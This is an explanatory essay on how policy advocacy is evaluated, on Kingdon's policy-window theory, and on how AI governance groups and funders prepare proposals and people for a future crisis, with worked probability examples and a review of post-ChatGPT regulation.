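# Policy advocacy evaluation and AI governance strategy

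## Why policy advocacy is hard to judge by its results

Policy advocacy is organised effort to change government decisions. It includes research, persuasion, coalition-building and lobbying, and may target legislators, regulators, courts or the press. Advocacy evaluation is the practice of judging how well such efforts work. It took shape in the United States in the mid-2000s, when several large charitable foundations that had begun to fund advocacy found that their methods for assessing clinics and social programmes worked badly on campaigns.

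Many groups in AI governance (the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI) write proposals, train people and build relationships with officials before a crisis makes governments willing to act. When a crisis comes, they want to have a workable plan and someone present at the discussions who can explain it.

If no crisis comes for some years, a group of this kind will have no law to show for its work, just like a group that has wasted its funders' money. The tools of advocacy evaluation come mostly from campaigns on health and child welfare, but the people who built them were trying to distinguish between these two kinds of group.

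### Basic terms

Evaluation is the systematic use of data to find out whether an effort is working and what has resulted from it. Julia Coffman, then a consultant at the Harvard Family Research Project, argued in 2007 that evaluating advocacy is in many ways like evaluating anything else. Evaluators still use interviews and surveys, and still begin by asking how people expect the effort to work.

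A theory of change is a written chain of steps from an activity to its intended result. *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities* (Guthrie, Louie and colleagues, 2005) reproduces an exercise in which advocates join the steps with the words "so that". They seek more media coverage of children without health insurance, so that public awareness rises, so that policymakers learn more and take an interest, so that policies change, so that more children have insurance. Any step can fail to lead to the next. Newspapers may cover the problem for months without influencing any legislators, and an evaluator who has the chain in writing knows to check whether the coverage had that effect.

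An interim outcome is a change that advocates expect on the way to a policy result, such as a legislator becoming a public champion of the issue. Guthrie and colleagues treat a rise in the number of officials who agree to co-sponsor a bill as a measure of an interim outcome, whereas the number of officials an organisation contacts measures only its activity.

Contribution is the part an advocate played in a result that had several causes. According to the Harvard Family Research Project's *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* (2009), evaluators who want to hold advocates to account mostly ask whether there is a "credible and defensible case" that the advocates contributed, and do not try to prove that they caused the result. Contribution is easier to show than causation, but evaluators still have to ask whether the result would have been different without the advocates, because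 even a group that sent one letter in the week before a vote contributed in the loosest sense.

### How advocacy differs from a vaccination programme

A vaccination programme has a fixed aim. Its staff can count the doses they give, and researchers can compare vaccinated children with similar unvaccinated ones. In the Harvard Family Research Project's *Pioneers in the Field* (2007), a set of interviews with funders, Sheri Brady, who directed public policy at the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, said that an advocacy funder cannot count "how many kids got shots". Patton's *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008) attributes the difference to the unit of analysis, which in advocacy is a policy rather than a programme. This limits statistical analysis, because a bill passes or fails once, while a programme that treats thousands of people supplies thousands of cases.

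Advocates also change their goals partway through a campaign, often for good reasons. *Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations* (Foster, Harrington and colleagues, 2016) draws on evaluations of four American initiatives to widen health insurance. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that states could choose whether to extend Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to more adults. In states that were slow to decide, some advocates set aside their goals for children's coverage and fought for the larger expansion. An evaluator who held them to their original plan would have recorded this sensible change as a failure.

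Unlike most clinics, advocates often face well-funded opponents, and they can also lose because of an election or a recession. The Texas groups that Foster and colleagues followed built support for the Medicaid expansion among churches and chambers of commerce and argued that it would serve the state's economic interest, an approach that seemed to help in other states. Texas did not expand Medicaid. The evaluators had enough evidence of the campaign's quality to conclude that it failed because elected officials saw the matter only in political terms, but without that evidence the loss would have looked like the result of bad advocacy.

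Advocates sometimes succeed by preventing a change that their opponents want. Reisman, Gienapp and Stachowiak (2007), in *A Guide to Measuring Advocacy and Policy*, note that evaluators usually think of outcomes as progress, although advocates may spend years defending an existing law. If a repeal never reaches a vote, there is little record of it, and it is hard to know whether it was ever a serious threat.

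When a policy changes, many people have worked on it. Guthrie and colleagues point out that there is no control group, since nobody can rerun the campaign with one organisation missing. Even an evaluator who interviews every important participant will seldom find agreement on what caused the outcome. Funders can do harm by pressing to know who deserves credit. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, warn that if one member of a coalition receives the credit for a win, every member will claim it, and the coalition may suffer.

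Advocacy can also take much longer to produce results than a grant lasts. Foundations typically make grants for one to three years, but *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) estimates that a major win may take 20. Progress is also uneven, because change often comes during a policy window, a short period in which a government is unusually willing to act on an issue. An evaluation in year 19 may therefore find no results, even if a law passes within the next two years.

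Counting advocacy groups' activities does not show how much influence they had. In one initiative that Foster and colleagues studied, seven state groups carried out 822 separate activities in three years, and the evaluators saw that no one could use that total to argue that the groups had been influential. Coffman gives the example of email campaigns, in which the number of emails sent was easy to collect but was little evidence of whether anyone had read them. Members of Congress were receiving an estimated 200 million messages a year, most of them electronic, and some offices had put up barriers, such as a simple sum that the sender had to solve.

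### A worked example: judging a group by its wins

Some arithmetic shows how little a record of wins and losses can reveal when windows are rare. Every number here is invented.

Suppose a policy window has a 10% chance of opening in any year. When one opens, preparation doubles a group's chance of winning the policy it wants, from 20% to 40%. A funder supports a group for five years, and for simplicity, only the first window in that period counts.

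The probability that no window opens in five years is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. That leaves 41% for at least one window. The chances of a win over the five years are then:

- prepared group: 0.41 × 0.40 = 16.4%
- unprepared group: 0.41 × 0.20 = 8.2%

Now suppose the funder does not know which kind of group it has backed and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Five years pass without a win, which happens to 83.6% of prepared groups and 91.8% of unprepared ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the group is prepared is now 0.836 / (0.836 + 0.918), or about 48%, so the funder has learned almost nothing. Four such periods, or 20 years without a win, would lower that chance only to about 41%.

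A win is more informative. After a win, the probability that the group was prepared is 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.082), or 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the funder has been supporting an unprepared group that got lucky.

A patient funder might try to find out whether prepared groups win more often by collecting many cases. The usual standards for such a comparison are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If preparation raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, the funder would need about 250 independent cases each of prepared and unprepared groups, or 500 five-year periods in all. If it raised the rate from 30% to 40%, the funder would need roughly 1,150 of each.

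Looking only at cases in which a window opened would help, since the others contain no information about who wins. About 80 cases of each kind would then be enough under the original assumptions. But someone would still have to wait for those windows, and the estimate assumes that the cases are independent. One national crisis opens the same window for every group in the country that works on the issue. If fifty groups all lose because the governing party changes that month, the funder has much closer to one observation than to fifty.

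A vaccination programme can enrol 500 children in a season, but no field of policy has 500 separate crises to study, certainly not one as young as AI governance.

### The turn to interim outcomes

Early advocacy evaluators reached the same conclusion for a practical reason. Their grants ended before results could appear, so they needed something to observe in the meantime. Guthrie and colleagues considered "Did policy change?" the wrong question for most one-year grants. They preferred to ask how far the group had improved the conditions for change, or whether it had taken the necessary steps.

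Interim outcomes are attractive because they happen much more often than wins. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of prepared groups and 30% of unprepared ones have at least one legislator willing to introduce their proposal. An evaluator who initially gave a group a 50% chance of being prepared would raise that to 73% after finding such a legislator, or lower it to 22% after finding none. About 15 groups of each kind would be enough to confirm that prepared groups are more likely to have a willing legislator, without waiting for a policy window.

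Coffman also argues that judging advocacy by policy change alone is unfair, using the example of the Million Mom March, a protest against weak American gun laws in May 2000. Estimates of the crowd ran as high as 750,000, but gun policy did not change, at least not right away. By that measure the march was a disappointment. Yet a national network of 75 local chapters formed afterwards, and a friend of Coffman's who had never been politically active became a key figure in one of them. The example supports the claim that a march can lead people to keep working for its cause, but it does not show that those people went on to change any law.

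Interpreting an interim outcome takes some knowledge of the issue. Brady's example was a briefing that ten legislators attend, which might be a poor turnout for a popular cause but might be a major success for one that no legislator has yet taken up. This makes it risky to compare groups on a common scale.

### The start of the field

Morariu and Brennan date the beginning of advocacy evaluation to 2005, when a group of funders formed around the Annie E. Casey Foundation, The Atlantic Philanthropies and The California Endowment. The California Endowment, a large health funder, had commissioned the study by Guthrie and colleagues, who interviewed 20 evaluation experts and found no method or set of measures in widespread use. Much of the existing knowledge was held by a few practitioners or recorded in reports that foundations did not share. The study recommended that funders and advocates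 agree on a theory of change and on markers of progress at the start of a grant, because by the end people tended to forget how their plans had changed and to describe what had happened too favorably.

The Casey Foundation, which works on behalf of disadvantaged children, followed in 2007 with the guide by Reisman and colleagues, who bluntly criticized earlier practice. Some funders had counted newspaper articles, and others had expected new legislation within a single grant period. At the opposite extreme, a few had paid for before-and-after surveys of random samples of the population. The guide listed outcome categories so that funders and advocates could at least use the same terms.

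In the same year, the Harvard Family Research Project devoted an issue of its periodical, *The Evaluation Exchange*, to the subject. Its founder, Heather Weiss, wrote that advocacy had long been considered "hard to measure" and that evaluators had tended to avoid it, but that the field had grown quickly in the past year. The American Evaluation Association also launched a topical interest group on Advocacy and Policy Change in 2007. By 2012 the group had nearly 800 members, according to Devlin-Foltz and Fagen.

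The Harvard Family Research Project's 2009 guide turned the new thinking into a worksheet. Coffman developed its central diagram with staff of the three foundations, and more than 50 funders, evaluators and advocates helped refine it. Users trace a path through lists of activities, 16 interim outcomes and seven policy goals. The interim outcomes include new champions, media coverage and "political will", meaning policymakers' willingness to act. The goals include blocking a proposal and protecting an existing policy, so the diagram also covers purely defensive campaigns.

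Advocates were slower to take up evaluation. Innovation Network, an evaluation firm, surveyed 211 advocacy organisations in 2008 and found that only 25% had ever evaluated their advocacy and 17% had worked with an outside evaluator. One consultant told Morariu and Brennan that many grantees panicked at the word "evaluation" because they thought it meant they had to show a policy win. Reisman and colleagues report a deeper objection from some advocates, who said that large social movements do not progress directly from activity to result, and that funders who demand such progress push money towards narrow work.

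A harder problem with the method is that a count of champions or trained staff cannot show how much preparation improves the chance of winning, which is what a funder most needs to know in a real campaign. The invented example simply assumed that preparation doubled that chance. Kane, Levine and colleagues acknowledge in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* that the field has lacked good, rigorous examples of how to examine cause and effect between advocacy and policy change. Seven years after the California study, Devlin-Foltz and Fagen still listed among their open questions whether building an organisation's capacity for advocacy predicts later policy wins.

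## How policy windows open, in theory

The arithmetic above assumed that policy windows open at random and that a prepared group does better when one opens. Both ideas owe much to John Kingdon, an American political scientist who asked in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the US federal government took up some issues in health and transport and ignored others. Kingdon never tried to turn the book into a general theory. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* gives most of the credit for doing so to Nikolaos Zahariadis, who applied Kingdon's ideas to Britain and France in the 1990s and gave them their usual name, the multiple streams framework.

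Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, working out the options and picking the best one happen separately and in any order, rather than one after another as in a textbook account of government. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model of 1972, an account of decisions in universities, in which people with a favourite solution often wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add in *Multiple streams analysis* that the solution may have to come first, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a response from scratch.

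The framework also assumes that policymakers are short of time and that most issues are ambiguous, meaning people can interpret the same facts in several ways. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) gives the example of COVID-19, which people could treat as a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy or globalisation. More data reduces uncertainty but does not settle which of these descriptions to use. Since many policymakers have no firm view yet, a person with a persuasive description can influence what they come to want.

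### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon described three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions that policymakers have come to regard as problems. They may learn of a condition from an indicator such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on an existing programme, or from a focusing event, a sudden event such as a disaster that draws attention to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that a change in an indicator matters more than its level. A rise in unemployment from 6% to 10% attracts notice, but a rate that is always 10% attracts little. The scale of a focusing event also matters. One plane crash with four casualties may never become a public issue, while five crashes of the same type of plane, with 200 casualties each, would look like a crisis.

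Even a major disaster may not hold attention for long. Kingdon thought that to do so, it had to reinforce a worry already "in the back of people's minds". Someone, whom later writers call a problem broker, also has to persuade policymakers that the condition is a matter for government. Officials may give a problem sustained attention only if they know a solution exists, so preparing a solution may affect whether the problem gets attention at all.

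In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, legislative staff, academics and interest-group analysts develop proposals. These circulate for years, and most are never adopted. To survive, a proposal must fit the specialists' values, and they must believe it would work in practice, which Kingdon called technical feasibility. Its cost must also be tolerable, and there must be a reasonable chance that the public and elected officials will accept it. Advocates often scale a proposal down to reduce its cost. They also have an easier time if officials could carry it out under existing law.

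Kingdon called the slow work of winning acceptance "softening up". Advocates go to lunch with people, circulate papers, testify at hearings and draft bills. When others object, the advocates revise the proposal and try again. On Kingdon's account, much of the useful work happens in this period, before any window opens.

The criteria may not hold everywhere. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a study of China in which a politically acceptable proposal gained attention because it was technically infeasible. The bureaucracy could not deal with it routinely, so more powerful people had to take an interest.

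The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning politicians' sense of what the public will support. Politicians can misread this mood, and Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, cite research on German labour-market reforms in which key figures did so. They consider the stream ready once an influential politician, such as the responsible minister, backs a proposal and is willing to assemble a majority for it, even if that majority doesn't exist yet.

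### How a window opens and closes

A policy window can open because of a problem, as when an indicator worsens sharply or a disaster strikes. It can also open because of politics, as when a new government takes office or the national mood changes. Some windows are predictable, including those that open with elections and annual budgets.

Scholars disagree on whether a good proposal can open a window by itself. Cairney and Zahariadis allow that growing acceptance of a solution may open one, while Herweg and colleagues say that windows open only because of problems or politics. If they are right, a group cannot bring its opportunity closer by improving its proposal, even if it spends ten years doing so. In their guide to case studies, Herweg and colleagues add that interest groups do not open windows either, because they mostly try to block or adapt proposals already on the agenda.

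Once a window is open, someone has to connect a proposal to the problem and persuade the people in power that it suits them. Kingdon called a person or group that invests time and reputation in doing this a policy entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs need persistence, because most attempts fail, and access to decision-makers, which may come from expertise, speaking for a large group or holding office. Ken Livingstone held office as Mayor of London when he promoted a charge for driving in the city centre and tied his re-election to its success. Most advocates have much less power. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", since they can prepare for a window but cannot open it themselves.

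A disaster does not determine how a government will respond. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American advocates and officials raised the issues of airport security, national defence and civil liberties. Hurricane Katrina led to arguments about poverty, race, environmental damage and the federal emergency system. In both cases, people competed to define the problem, and many had held their views for years.

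Kingdon's book was mainly about how issues reach the agenda. Later writers added a second stage, the "decision window", in which a politician uses package deals and concessions to gather the votes to pass a proposal. The law may therefore be quite different from the entrepreneur's proposal.

Most windows close unused. Attention moves to something else, or a minister who cared about the issue leaves office. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem after taking even a small step. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal while people are still interested. After a disaster, no one knows how long interest will last, so many groups rush to get their issue in first.

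### Punctuated equilibrium

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a related theory called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short burst. Like Kingdon, they start from the limits on attention. Senior politicians can follow only a few issues at once, so in most areas the same specialists and officials keep running policy with little interference. When senior politicians do take up an issue, their intense attention can upset those arrangements.

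The two theories differ on how much softening up a successful proposal needs. According to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016), proposals in Kingdon's account change slowly until they are consistent with existing practice. Baumgartner and Jones (a different Jones) think that radical change can happen quickly if the decision moves to a venue, such as another committee or level of government, where people are less committed to the old policy. Advocates then have less need to soften up the established specialists, who are no longer in charge.

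This matters to a group deciding what to do while no policy window is open. Kingdon's account suggests the group should try to influence the specialists who already deal with the issue, while punctuated equilibrium suggests it might do better to find an institution where those specialists have little influence. Cairney and Jones think each theory may suit different cases and that the two can be used side by side. They are probably right, but the group still has no way to know in advance which theory suits its case.

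### Predictions that could turn out false

For a long time it was hard to say what evidence would count against Kingdon's framework. Zahariadis and several colleagues have since written hypotheses for it. The main one is that an issue is more likely to rise on the agenda if a policy window opens, all three streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Since the claim is about likelihood, one exception does not refute it. To test it, researchers have to compare cases that meet the conditions with cases that do not.

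| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Issues rise more often when a window is open, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur is active. | Issues rise about as often when one of these is missing. |
| During a window, a proposal that specialists already accept has a better chance. | Proposals that specialists had rejected or never seen do equally well. |
| Politicians are more receptive to ideas that their party "owns", that suit the national mood and that powerful groups do not strongly oppose. | Politicians take up unpopular and strongly opposed ideas equally often. |
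| Entrepreneurs succeed more often if they are persistent and have good access to power. | Newcomers without contacts succeed equally often. |

The second prediction matters most for groups that prepare proposals before a crisis. If it is false, a group could do nearly as well by waiting for the crisis and writing a proposal that week.

Some newer hypotheses are more specific. For example, Herweg and colleagues predict that people in autocracies are more likely to raise a problem if the government's earlier policy did not cause it, because officials fear punishment for reporting failures. Evidence that officials report failed programmes as readily as natural disasters would count against this.

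Critics object most to the idea of the window itself. Cairney and Zahariadis report a complaint, which they associate with the political scientist Paul Sabatier, that windows appear as a "deus ex machina", a device that scholars bring in afterwards to explain what happened. Scholars decide whether a window was open by looking at whether the law passed. An advocacy group with no results can likewise always tell its funders that its window never opened.

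Cairney and Zahariadis concede that researchers have not fully answered how anyone knows that a window has opened. In reply, Herweg and colleagues propose defining windows by observable changes, such as an election or a worsening indicator, and studying the windows that led to nothing. Zahariadis had done this in a study of British Rail, the state railway, which the government privatised in 1993. He identified four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, and compared the failed attempts with the successful one. Other researchers have examined why President Nixon's administration did not get a national sales tax for education onto the agenda.

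This is a good reply for political windows, since the date of an election does not depend on what happened next. It is less convincing for problem windows. Herweg and colleagues say that policymakers must have considered the event relevant, and suggest looking for signs that those policymakers feared losing re-election. Their example is the German government under Gerhard Schröder, which had promised to reduce unemployment but acted only half a year before an election was due. If the main evidence that politicians were afraid is that they acted, the argument is circular again. Researchers need interviews or speeches from before the decision, and these are not always available.

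### How researchers have used the framework

Most researchers who use the framework have not tested it in this way. Cairney and Jones examined 41 articles, drawn mainly from a list that Zahariadis had compiled to show how promising the research was. Few made a serious connection to wider policy theory, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Cairney and Jones checked this against a larger review of 1,933 citations of the framework since 2000, which found 311 articles that applied it, most of them superficially. They attribute this partly to a low "barrier to entry", because a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or even a couple of chapters.

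The framework has become more popular since then. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count another 334 applications in 66 countries between 2014 and 2022. They acknowledge the complaints about rigour and try to answer them with a guide to good practice, as do Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Zahariadis in *How to conduct a multiple streams study* (2022). Zohlnhöfer and Herweg argue that some of the old criticisms no longer hold because researchers now have shared definitions and hypotheses, although they admit that authors can still tell a story without testing anything. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), Cairney calls the framework one of the biggest successes in the study of policy but says this success has "shaky foundations".

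Some researchers have tried to compare many cases at once. Teachers College's *Recent Publication by Daniel Shephard* describes one such study, which looked for combinations of conditions behind successful advocacy. It found that working with officials from the inside was broadly more effective than confronting them from outside, but a mixture of the two may work better on issues affecting marginalised communities. A comparison like this is closer to what an evaluator needs than another single case. The many existing case studies mainly show that Kingdon's terms are easy to apply, and they don't estimate how much preparation raises the chance of winning.

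### AI incidents in US strategy, 2016 to 2020

Researchers have seldom applied the framework to technology policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used it to study how the US government described AI in the years before ChatGPT. Schiff analysed 63 of the key strategy documents that the federal government had collected on AI.gov, about 2,300 pages in all, and labelled paragraphs by the events, problems and solutions they mentioned. Schiff classed focusing events as "traditional" if they concerned matters such as technical advances, military rivalry or industry's adoption of AI, and as "transformative" if they were protests, scandals or disasters.

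Nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one of these, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Very few of the many incidents that had occurred, including wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes, appeared in the documents. The documents also contained little about public warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

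Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Ethical language was often concentrated in introductions and mission statements, and officials tended to value public trust as a way to get more people to use AI. More than half of the proposed solutions fell into four groups: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and development, access to data, and training for workers.

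Schiff tentatively suggests that Kingdon's criteria for survival explain the gap between the concerns and the solutions. Officials could imagine technical fixes for privacy, but changes to taxes or the welfare system may have been outside what they considered acceptable. Feasibility was a problem even for modest ideas. A 2019 document from the Commerce Department and its standards agency reported broad agreement that technical standards should take account of ethics, but no clear idea how to do this. Agencies also tended to stay within their usual work. The road safety agency knew how to deal with vehicle safety but had no obvious way to deal with inequality.

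One person did all the coding. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so incidents may have affected legislators or the public without appearing in them. Schiff also used a broader definition of a focusing event than most scholars do, counting developments that were not sudden or harmful, which probably raised the traditional share. Still, several years of widely reported incidents had little visible effect on how federal agencies described the reasons for an AI strategy, which should worry anyone who expects harmful incidents to change policy by themselves.

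### The window after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. The release drew attention without a disaster because millions of people, including legislators, could try the technology for themselves.

Problem brokers soon offered competing accounts of what it meant. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and thousands of people signed it. In May, leading researchers and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Others worried more about jobs, copyright or false information, and some saw a race their country had to win.

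Governments differed in what they had ready. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the member states agreed on their position less than a week after ChatGPT's release. The original proposal mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and was a poor fit for general-purpose models, but legislators could add rules for such models to the bill already in progress. Chinese regulators had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and they issued binding measures for generative AI in July 2023.

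American officials had mostly voluntary guidance, such as the framework for managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he supported licensing for the most powerful models. Congress had not agreed on a bill, and no agency was ready to issue licences.

Politics also differed between the US, Britain and the EU. Republicans controlled the US House of Representatives and Democrats the Senate, and President Biden's administration relied mainly on existing powers. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took a personal interest in AI and held an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Late in the EU negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. The final act kept binding rules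 but limited the stricter ones to the most capable models.

| Measure | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024. | Binding |
| Chinese measures on generative AI | They took effect in August 2023. | Binding |
| US executive order on AI | President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. | Binding in part, including a duty on developers of the largest models to report safety tests |
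| US company commitments | Seven companies made safety promises in July 2023, and others joined later. | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU endorsed it in November 2023. | Not binding |
| British and American AI safety institutes | Both governments had announced them by early November 2023. | Public bodies that depended on companies' consent to test models before release |
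| Pause in training | No government adopted it. | None |

This fits Kingdon's account fairly well. The EU and China, which had texts or earlier rules to build on, produced binding measures, while the proposed pause, which had been through very little softening up, was not adopted. But the framework is easy to fit to events after they happen. European and Chinese officials had drafts because they already wanted to regulate AI, and that wish could explain both the drafts and the laws. The EU would probably have passed some kind of AI Act without ChatGPT, whose release seems to have had more effect on what the act covered than on whether it passed.

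The British institute is a better fit for punctuated equilibrium. The government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into an institute by November, which left little time to win over established specialists. It also created a new body, whose head reported to the prime minister, rather than giving the work to an existing regulator.

A lack of knowledge may also have limited what governments could do. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) argues that the framework relies on too narrow an idea of ambiguity and overlooks high epistemic uncertainty, in which people do not know enough about the issue itself. In 2023 nobody had a reliable test of whether a model was dangerous. The American order and the EU act both used training computation as a rough substitute. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the act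 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A pause would have needed a similar threshold and a way to decide when it was safe to resume.

### What this implies for advance preparation

If Kingdon was right, the main advantage of preparation is time, because a serious proposal can take years to develop and a window may close within months. Besides writing the proposal, specialists need to have raised their objections, someone needs to have worked out the cost, and at least one influential politician needs to be willing to take it up. An evaluator can check all of this before a window opens, without relying on the group's opinion of its own readiness.

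In theory, proposals also have an advantage if they suit more than one kind of crisis. A rule requiring developers to report their safety tests could address concerns about weapons, fraud or unreliable products. A pause in training appeals mainly to people who think the technology is advancing too fast, and may be of little use to a minister facing a wave of AI-assisted fraud.

Opponents can prepare for the same window. A company that expects a crisis can have a voluntary code ready, which a government in a hurry may find easier to adopt than a law. Opponents may also have the simpler task, since they can succeed by delaying a decision until attention moves on. Some windows favour them from the start. President Trump's election in November 2024 opened one for people who wanted less regulation and were ready for it. The Republican Party's platform had promised in July to repeal President Biden's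 executive order on AI, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

This makes the effect of preparation harder to measure. In the earlier invented example, an unprepared group had a 20% chance of winning during a window, and preparation raised it to 40%. Suppose that prepared opponents halve the group's chance in either case:

| | Opponents unprepared | Opponents prepared |
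|---|---|---|
| **Group unprepared** | 20% | 10% |
| **Group prepared** | 40% | 20% |

When both sides prepare, the group wins 20% of the time, the same as when neither does. An evaluator who compared the group's record with that of unprepared groups from a time when opponents paid little attention would conclude that preparation had achieved nothing. But if the group stopped preparing while its opponents continued, its chance of winning would fall to 10%. The evaluator can avoid this mistake only by also finding out what the opponents had prepared.

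## How AI governance groups plan for a crisis

Several people and organisations in AI governance have published plans for a crisis. An evaluator can list the assumptions behind these plans. For example, anyone who recommends drafting a treaty in advance must believe that governments might sign one in a crisis if a text were ready.

### Preparing people before policies

The strategy predates ChatGPT. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) reasoned backwards from the decisions that would matter most. At some point a head of state, a general or a chief executive will make an important decision about AI, and research is useful if it helps that person decide well. Research can do this by supplying technical solutions or strategic insights, and by producing competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

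Many funders value research mainly for its written answers. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the finished product should be. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from other things, such as training researchers, giving authority to thoughtful people and bringing newcomers into the field. If that is even roughly right, an evaluator who counts a group's reports misses most of what the group has achieved.

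Dafoe thought that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need to control them. When governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe, the technical details of making a bomb, and the individuals involved. General Leslie Groves almost stopped the most serious American plan, and Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it poorly. Nobody in 1913 could have written a text to suit those negotiations. Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts who can adapt what they know and who already have the trust of the people in power.

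GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, described much of the field's work in 2020 as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions.

Funders also had reason to invest in people because they did not know which policies to support. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American foundation, described this problem in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* as "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

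The possibility that a grant could do harm greatly reduces its expected value. In Muehlhauser's example, a grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If the grant also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 30% chance of doing nothing, its expected value falls to 10 units.

In 2021 AI governance was still short of people with the right skills and motivation, and its most experienced members disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. Such questions were also hard to divide into projects for outside researchers. But people can build credibility with officials before they know which policy to promote. Advice to newcomers therefore included spending years doing so to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years in which governments and companies would make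 the most important decisions.

Muehlhauser cites as an inspiring example the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Two foundations had funded a group that studied the danger, and the president of one of them arranged for Ash Carter and the other researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said their report had an "astounding effect". By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. But the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, so the briefing may have improved or hastened a law they would have proposed anyway. Muehlhauser uses the act only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and does not claim that AI will follow the same course.

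### Current plans

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues consider binding international cooperation on the most advanced AI close to impossible at present. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry, China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models, and many smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for them than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from past crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise.

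Their first recommendation is an "off-the-shelf" treaty, which governments would draft now and keep until they were willing to sign it. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a full American-led draft existed years before other countries were ready to agree. An AI treaty would have a fixed core that set out its scope and main duties, with separate parts for use after different kinds of crisis, such as a biological attack or a failure in the financial system. Governments would also agree on "red lines", or unacceptable risks, and on what to do if someone crossed one.

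Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies. Each country would define in advance what counts as an AI emergency. Officials could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system, subject to oversight by the courts. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down.

Other recommendations are about communication. Governments would rehearse how to explain a crisis to the public, and allies would investigate incidents together so they could announce the cause jointly. Officials in rival countries would have private channels to each other, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail, so they would need agreed ways to share it in an emergency.

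Wilkinson and colleagues say that states must agree on the treaty's main duties at the drafting stage, but they also think the leading states cannot agree at present. Their answer to this difficulty is that a draft commits nobody, so diplomats can talk more freely and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. This might produce a text, but governments would then face the hardest questions in the middle of an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "second-best" to reaching agreement before one.

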